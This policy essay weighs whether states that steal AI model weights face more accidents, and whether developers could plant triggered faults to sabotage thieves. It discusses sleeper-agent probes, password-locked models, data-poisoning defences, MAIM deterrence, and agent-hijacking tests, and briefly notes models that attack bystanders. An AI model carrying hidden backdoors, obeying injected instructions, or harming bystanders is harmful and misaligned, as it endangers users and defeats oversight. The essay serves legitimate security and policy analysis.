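A thief can also check the model's internal activity for signs of planted behaviour. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers used this activity to tell almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. They cautioned that the method might work only because of how they had planted the behaviour.

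### Getting the input to the right system

The victim's access to the model's inputs depends on the job the thief gives the model. A targeting system has to look at the victim's vehicles, which the victim can paint. A hacking agent that breaks into the victim's network will read whatever files the victim has left there. An intelligence system may collect the victim's web pages and radio messages. But a model that schedules maintenance at the thief's own power stations may never read anything the victim wrote.

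The input also has to reach the model intact. A pattern that makes the model fail in a laboratory may not work when it is filmed from a different angle, in rain or through dust. Other software in the thief's system may shrink the picture, or translate or summarise the document, before the model receives it. The victim cannot test the input on those components unless it has spied on them as well.

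The victim must also know where the stolen model is running. Suppose intelligence officers are 30% sure that a particular command system uses it, and there is a 36% chance that a planted fault has survived and will work. The chance of success is then only about 11%, even if the trigger is certain to reach the system. These odds might justify placing triggers in many places with little effort, but they are too low to rely on when planning a battle.

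### Making stolen data useless

Another approach is to make whatever is stolen fail from the start unless it is used with a secret key. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, tried this on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts that a language model can search before it answers. Their method, AURA, adds plausible false facts to the database and marks each with an encrypted tag. The owner's software uses the key to find the tags and discard the false facts before they reach the model.

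Without the key, a thief's system answered only about 5% of questions correctly. The owner's system gave exactly the same answers as before and took at most about 14% longer. Standard anomaly detection methods found at most about 4% of the false facts. After the strongest cleaning method removed nearly 20% of them, the thief's system still answered only about 18% of the questions correctly.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the thief did not have the key, but an intruder who can copy the database may be able to copy the key too. They also argued that anyone with enough experts to check every fact could have built the database without stealing it. This argument is weaker for a state, which may have the experts but be short of time.

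The method is hard to apply to model weights. Facts in a database are separate entries, so software can remove the false ones, but a model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers that it uses together. The nearest equivalent is a model that performs badly unless its prompt contains a password. A thief would fine-tune the model anyway, which could remove this protection. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built such models in 2024 for a different purpose, and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password.

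### The Farewell dossier

The best-known attempt to make stolen technology fail dates from the Cold War. In 1981 KGB colonel Vladimir Vetrov gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. The French code-named him Farewell, and President Mitterrand shared the documents with President Reagan. They included a list of items Soviet agents still wanted.

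*The Farewell Dossier*, an article by Gus Weiss that the CIA published in 1996, is the main account of what followed. Weiss, who worked for the National Security Council, met the CIA's director in January 1982 and proposed supplying the items on the list in altered form, so that they "would appear genuine but would later fail". By his account, doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss may have exaggerated the success of his own idea, but his article is fairly good evidence that the programme existed.

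The famous part of the story is much less certain. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had also served on the council's staff, wrote that the CIA had tampered with pipeline software that the KGB obtained from a Canadian company. By his account, the software, after a delay, set pumps and valves to pressures the pipe could not bear, causing an explosion in Siberia visible from space. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a blog post from a group that collects declassified documents, repeated the story but acknowledged that the group had found no government records of the explosion.

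Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB office in the region where the blast would likely have happened, called the claim "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. He knew of only one gas explosion there in 1982, in April. Workers had laid a pipe in marshland without the bend and weights it needed. It rose to the surface, expanded in the daytime heat and snapped in the cold at night, and the fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away. Nobody was hurt, and crews repaired the damage in a day.

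Both men had an institution's reputation to protect, but the dates help settle whether the April explosion was sabotage. Reagan approved the plan in January 1982, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. That left about three months to alter the software, pass it to the KGB, have Soviet engineers install it and wait out the delay, which is very little time, so the explosion was probably not sabotage. Nobody has documented another that fits Reed's description. Weiss mentions the turbines but no software or explosion, though he may not have been free to write about everything he knew. The explosion Reed described remains unproven and should not count as a precedent for induced failure on that scale.

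The deception programme is a better precedent, but the CIA had a large advantage over an AI developer. It knew what the KGB wanted, so it could give faulty goods to the KGB alone. A developer rarely knows that a theft is coming, and the weights a thief would take are the ones its customers depend on. The developer could instead leave a doctored decoy model where an intruder would find it. The thief might detect a crude decoy by putting the same questions to it and to the public version of the model, but this would not expose a fault that appears only after a rare trigger.

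### Deterrence by sabotage

The victim may gain more from the threat of failure than from any single failure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states deter one another from trying to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, perhaps by tampering with weights or degrading the training, then with open cyberattacks and finally with strikes on data centres. Because training runs are unpredictable, covert sabotage could be mistaken for bad luck.

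The proposal concerns AI projects still in development, but a victim could make a similar threat about stolen models already in use. Some criticisms of MAIM apply to that threat more strongly than others.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. The objection is weaker for a stolen model in a weapon, because a thief that relies on the model may lose a battle if it is sabotaged in combat, which is a greater loss than going without a better weapon.

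In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states cannot see each other's progress well enough, so they may sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. His objection is stronger for stolen models, because satellites can photograph a large data centre, but outsiders cannot see a copied file or the decision to connect it to a missile battery.

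Critics and supporters of MAIM also disagree about whether it depends on knowing who carried out the sabotage. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, compares the proposal with nuclear deterrence, which depends on knowing whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by disabling the project, so it can succeed even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That is reasonable for a training run. But sabotage will not deter a thief that thinks it was an accident. The thief may also blame a real accident on sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

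The victim may also lose the option of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Similarly, if a thief gradually corrected the faults in its copy, the victim would have to choose between using force and doing nothing.

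### Costs to users, bystanders and the victim itself

A planted fault endangers the victim's own users first. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the planted behaviour never appeared in 100 inputs without the trigger. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Even a rate of one in a billion could mean regular failures in a model that handles billions of requests. An employee could also leak the trigger, or a criminal could find it by chance, and either could then use it against hospitals and banks.

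The fault could also spread to the developer's later models. Delaney and Acharya warn in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that a corrupted model used to train other models could pass its faults on to each generation. They had foreign saboteurs in mind, but a fault planted by the developer could spread the same way. Developers now use their models for much of their own research, so they would be risking their most valuable work.

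Bystanders are at risk because making a model fail is easier than choosing how it fails. A missile made to miss a warship, for example, may hit a ferry. If the United States did cause the Siberian explosion, it acted with "ghoulish indifference to whether it killed no one, someone, or thousands", in the words of The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way*. A victim could reduce this danger by aiming for failures that make a system stop, but that would take more knowledge of the thief's system than it is likely to have. In a crisis, a failed warning system could also make the thief think an attack had begun.

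Fear of sabotage could instead reduce accidents. Weiss told the CIA's director that his plan would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. A developer could create the same doubt without planting anything, by letting thieves believe that it had. The rumour would also make its own customers trust it somewhat less, because they would wonder whether it had sabotaged its models.

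The thief could not rule out a planted fault by testing. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion combinations, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. The thief might instead fine-tune the model heavily to try to erase any fault. That could work if the fault was carelessly planted, but it would make the developer's tests even less relevant. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that adapting a model can itself introduce new weaknesses, although larger models resist this better. A safer response would be to keep the model away from weapons and use it for work that people can check, such as code they can run on a practice network. This would reduce accidents even if the victim had not planted a fault.

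## Whether a stolen model adds risk beyond a state's own models

A state that steals no models will still put AI into its weapons, headquarters and hacking operations, and that AI will also cause accidents. Theft adds risk only if the stolen model causes more accidents than the model the state would have used otherwise, and it could cause fewer.

### Three baselines

Some states can use a model that they or their own companies trained. They can question the engineers who built it and check its training data. If an officer reports that the model confuses two kinds of radar, the engineers can look for a gap in that data and train a better version.

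A state can also download an open-weight model. The state will usually lack the training records, as a thief would, but many other people use the same model and publish the faults they find.

The remaining option is to distil a foreign model by training a new one on its answers to a set of questions. The state's engineers know what those questions and answers were, but not why the foreign model gave those answers. The new model may copy the foreign model's mistakes along with its skills.

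| Model | Can the state question its builders? | Does the state have the training records? | Can its engineers discuss faults with outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Open-weight | Rarely | Usually not | Yes |
| Distilled | Yes, but not the foreign model's builders | Yes, but not the foreign model's | Partly |
| Stolen | No | Only if it stole them too | No |

One model can fit several of these descriptions. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so Iran or North Korea can download its models as open-weight models. For China, the same models are domestic, because the government can also call on the company's engineers. If American agencies are right about distillation, the models are also partly copies.

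The added risk depends on which model the stolen one replaces. If a state replaces a domestic model, it loses the help of the people who built it. If it replaces an open-weight model, it loses less knowledge, but it gains only the difference in ability between the open model and the stolen one. If it replaces a distilled model, it may gain good behaviors that distillation failed to copy.

### How far open models trail closed ones

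In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open model's score to when that open model's weights became public. The scores came from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

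Government testers have mostly found longer gaps. In a May report, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which evaluates models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some were not public, so developers could not easily have prepared a model for those. Gaps measured mainly on public tests may therefore be too short. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a newer Chinese model comparable to closed models four to six months older, and AISI reached a similar result for hacking.

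| Open model | Measured by | Ability measured | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Raschka | General | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Raschka | General | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | General | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | General | 175 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
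| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The gap between the best models and open ones is also roughly how long a thief's advantage lasts. Suppose a state steals the best model on the day of its release, and open models trail by four months. If the state needs three months to put any model into service, it can have the stolen one running in month three and an equally good open one in month seven. The advantage lasts four months, unless the state steals a newer model.

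The advantage lasts longer if the thief takes an unreleased model. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, which his method cannot count. If a laboratory kept its best model private for three months, a thief who copied it on the first day would be seven months ahead of the free models instead of four.

A stolen model would probably be used first for hacking, where a few months of progress can separate a model that finds a flaw from one that can exploit it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes July tests on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on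 a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best closed models.

By September an open model had apparently caught up in hacking ability with a closed one that was only five months old. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. The committees concluded that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is not much less than six, and the finding comes from a competitor of Zhipu. Still, by September a state could download a model with hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview's, which it would have had to steal in April.

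CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far behind they are. That approach also suits accident risk, because a gap in months does not show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. If a free model can already sort intercepted messages well enough for commanders to rely on it, that use does not depend on theft. Theft matters most for jobs that the stolen model can do and the models already available to the state cannot.

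### Ability and authority

Officers who can see that a model is bad have a good reason to keep it away from important decisions. Chinese military researchers, for example, reported that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025). Institutions that favoured using DeepSeek still wanted military-grade checks and human authority over the system.

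A stolen model that made such mistakes half as often would look ready for work that nobody would give to V3. Its remaining mistakes would also be harder to notice, because reviewers who rarely find errors stop looking for them. A more capable model could therefore take more consequential actions, and a larger share of its errors could go uncaught.

Some of the PLA's plans would allow little human review, whichever model it used. One of the procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues collected was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. A small staff could not check every instruction to 80 aircraft. But the collection included no requests for major weapons systems.

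The PLA's doubts about its own officers, however, suggest that stealing a better model could reduce accidents. If commanders delegate decisions because they distrust their officers, they may delegate them to whatever model they have. A better model would then do the same job with fewer errors. The effect of theft on accident risk therefore depends largely on whether commanders give a model authority based on its ability or on the army's need, and neither the procurement requests nor the researchers' papers show which.

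### Unfamiliar faults and secrecy

A state that steals a model knows less about the model's faults than the developer does, because it did not build the model. This adds risk mainly compared with using a domestic model, since an army that downloads an open model did not build that one either.

Open models have an advantage over stolen ones, though, because outsiders examine them in public. Anyone, including a Chinese officer, can learn from CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 which kinds of attack that model resists. A state that steals a model gets some of this help if the victim also sells the model, since customers and researchers publish the faults they find in the hosted version. It gets none if nobody else has used the model, but a model like that would also keep the state ahead for longest.

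Secrecy leaves a military knowing even less about a stolen model because fewer people can test it. Over about six months in 2025, Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies won most of the contracts. An army could not publish such a notice for a stolen American model and would probably give the work to a few trusted institutes.

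This argument rests on reasoning, since no public record shows how secrecy has affected the testing of a stolen model. It is also weaker when the state's own model is secret, because an army that trains a model on classified signals cannot show that model to outsiders either.

### Haste with domestic models

The PLA began trying out DeepSeek's models quickly, even though no theft was involved. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By May, a senior designer who had worked on two of China's fighter jets had said his team was using DeepSeek, and the procurement documents followed over the next few months. Cheung and Lau report that Chinese defence institutes had meanwhile found faults in the testing. Response times varied, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

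Some of the researchers' technical claims are also doubtful. They describe V3 as more compact than R1 and so better suited to small autonomous craft, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion weights, far too many for a drone. This shows that an army can misunderstand a model even when its own country's engineers built and published it.

Other evidence of military use is weaker. In *Artificial Eyes*, the security company Recorded Future judged that the PLA very likely uses models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba for intelligence work, as well as foreign ones from Meta and OpenAI. The report also cites patent applications for systems that process satellite images and write intelligence products, but these are evidence of design rather than use. A newsletter article, China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, describes a model launched in 2023 for planning,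 allocating forces and analysing intelligence. It says that PLA units already use the model, but a newsletter is a weak source for that claim.

Cheung and Lau call adoption nascent. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen in six months is a tiny share. The documents are good evidence that the PLA would try domestic models early and test some of them poorly, but weak evidence of how many systems now depend on these models.

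If a state would rush any model into service, theft is not the cause of its haste. Theft makes the state rush more only to the extent that a stolen model goes out of date faster than the state's own models, or that commanders use it for something they would otherwise have postponed.

### Whether careful training would come with the weights

A stolen model might also behave better than the one it replaced. Its developer may have spent months training it to resist manipulation and stay within its task, and the stolen weights include the effects of that training.

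The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading American developers founded, says in *Adversarial Distillation* that models copied by distillation still code well but have picked up "little, if any, of the safety training" that their sources received. This is plausible, because someone who wants a model's programming skill will ask it programming questions, and the answers contain few examples of the model refusing a request or stopping when it lacks permission. But the Forum gives no data, and its members sell the models that distillers copy.

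NIST, a US government agency, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in its September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to try to make an agent that reads it obey them instead of its user. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, ran malware and passed on their users' passwords.

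Hijacking matters for military accidents because a hacking agent reads whatever it finds on other people's machines. The same evaluation found that the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick to get past refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. That result matters much less here, because a thief would remove the refusals anyway.

The figure of 12 came from models that have since been superseded, but CNAS repeated it in June 2026 in the present tense, as if it described DeepSeek agents in general. A month later, CAISI reported that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks had ever worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models in the test, though not as long as the closed American ones. A Chinese developer can evidently train this resistance into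 a model, so at least part of the difference measured in 2025 has gone.

The American models' remaining advantage over GLM-5.2 in resisting hijacking may come from their developers' safeguards rather than their weights. In its 2026 security tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with those safeguards on, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. A thief would have to run a stolen American model without the safeguards, and the model might then resist hijacking no better than GLM-5.2 does. The thief's own fine-tuning could weaken its resistance further.

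Resistance to hijacking is also only one kind of good behaviour, and CAISI did not measure whether an agent attacks bystanders when it gets stuck. American models differ widely in this respect. Claude Mythos 5 did far worse than its successors, and a thief could get a model that behaves worse or one that behaves better.

A stolen American model could reduce errors caused by Chinese models repeating Communist Party positions. CAISI found in late 2025 that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. An intelligence officer who asked such a model how Taiwan's public would react to a blockade might get the official position instead of a forecast. A stolen American model would probably give the official position less often, unless someone fine-tuned it to do so.

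### A worked comparison with invented numbers

Multiplying systems, consequential actions per system, errors per action and the share of errors that nobody catches gives the expected number of accidents. Every number in this table is invented:

| Case | Systems | Actions per system each year | Error rate | Errors not caught | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic model | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
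| Stolen model, trusted more widely | 40 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 20 |
| Stolen model, use and review unchanged | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5 |

A more reliable stolen model can cause more accidents than a state's own model if people trust it more widely. For example, if the stolen model makes half as many errors per action, simply swapping it in reduces accidents from 5 to 2.5. But if the state also uses it in four times as many systems and its officers miss twice as large a share of the errors, accidents rise to 20.

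Each system has an accident once every two years on average with either the domestic model or the widely trusted stolen one, because weaker review cancels out the stolen model's halved error rate. The whole increase in accidents comes from having 40 systems instead of 10, so only somebody who counted accidents across the entire force would notice it.

Changing the baseline, the model the state would otherwise have used, can reverse the result. If the state would have used an open model that was nearly as good, and trusted it nearly as much, it might have had 35 systems, a 0.6% error rate and 9% of errors uncaught. That gives about 19 accidents a year, so theft adds only one. If it would instead have used a distilled model that seemed just as able but had a 0.8% error rate, then with 40 systems and 10% of errors uncaught it would have had 32 accidents a year. Stealing the original would have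 prevented 12 of them.

People make mistakes too, so some of the accidents on the extra systems may have happened without the model. When the state expands from 10 systems to 40, it gives the model 30,000 more actions a year. If officers had been taking those actions before, with the same rates of error and review as the domestic model, they would have caused 15 accidents themselves, and the total would have been 20 with or without the theft. The extra systems add the full 15 accidents only if nobody would have taken those actions otherwise.

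The comparison also depends on how much a stolen model would reduce errors. With four times as many systems and twice the share of uncaught errors, the error rate would have to fall to an eighth of the domestic model's, or 0.125%, just to keep accidents at 5. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then among the best American models, and the difference was usually smaller:

| Test | Failures, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Failures, GPT-5.5 |
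|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 68% | 29% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 56% | 22% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 26% | 19% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 10% | 4% |

These reductions range from about a quarter to three fifths, so the invented halving is reasonable. CAISI's statistical model, however, implies a much larger reduction on easy tasks. It gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and sets the chance of success at

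1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI scores GPT-5.5 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds of success by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro got a task wrong 1% of the time, GPT-5.5 would get it wrong about 0.07% of the time. At that error rate, even the widely trusted stolen model would cause about 3 accidents a year instead of 20.

The formula makes a strong case that theft can make a state safer only if the better model is equally far ahead on every task. On one set of competition mathematics problems, both models scored 96%, even though the formula would have predicted a clear lead for GPT-5.5. Military work may also involve many tasks on which a better model does not help much, because the remaining errors come from a bad database or an unfamiliar sensor.

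For China at the end of 2026, a stolen model would probably add little risk in routine staff work, because good domestic models exist and the PLA already wants to use them. It would add more risk in work that no domestic model can yet do, particularly if the stolen model was unreleased and commanders gave it more authority before they had learned its faults. A country with no AI industry is in a similar position because it can download most of the same models, though it has none of their developers at home.

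### Evidence that would decide between the cases

CAISI could test whether American models' resistance to hijacking is in the weights by repeating its hijacking tests with the developers' safeguards off. It already turns these safeguards off when it measures ability. If the American models still resisted hijacking clearly better than GLM-5.2, a thief would get that advantage along with the weights.

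The next step is to test whether that behaviour survives a thief's changes. Researchers could fine-tune an American open-weight model on military tasks, distil a second model from the original, and test both for hijacking and for attacks on bystanders. If the fine-tuned model did much better than the distilled one, stealing a model's weights would probably be safer than distilling the model. If both did badly, the Forum's warning about distilled models would apply to stolen ones too.

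Procurement records could show whether the PLA gives better models more authority. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, and the documents that Cheung and Lau describe come from 2025. If the later requests more often sought systems that act without approval, that would suggest it does. The original requests are no longer online, so a comparison would depend on the researchers' own collection. It would also have to allow for changes in policy and in what the PLA chooses to publish.

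The best evidence would come from a military's own logs before and after it replaced one model with a better one. The Pentagon has a 30-day target for adopting new models, so it should be making such replacements regularly. For each one, it could count the systems in use, the actions they took, their errors, and the share of errors that reviewers caught. If errors fell while use and review stayed the same, 2.5 accidents would be the better estimate for a stolen model. If every upgrade led to more systems in use and less review, the estimate of 20 would be closer.
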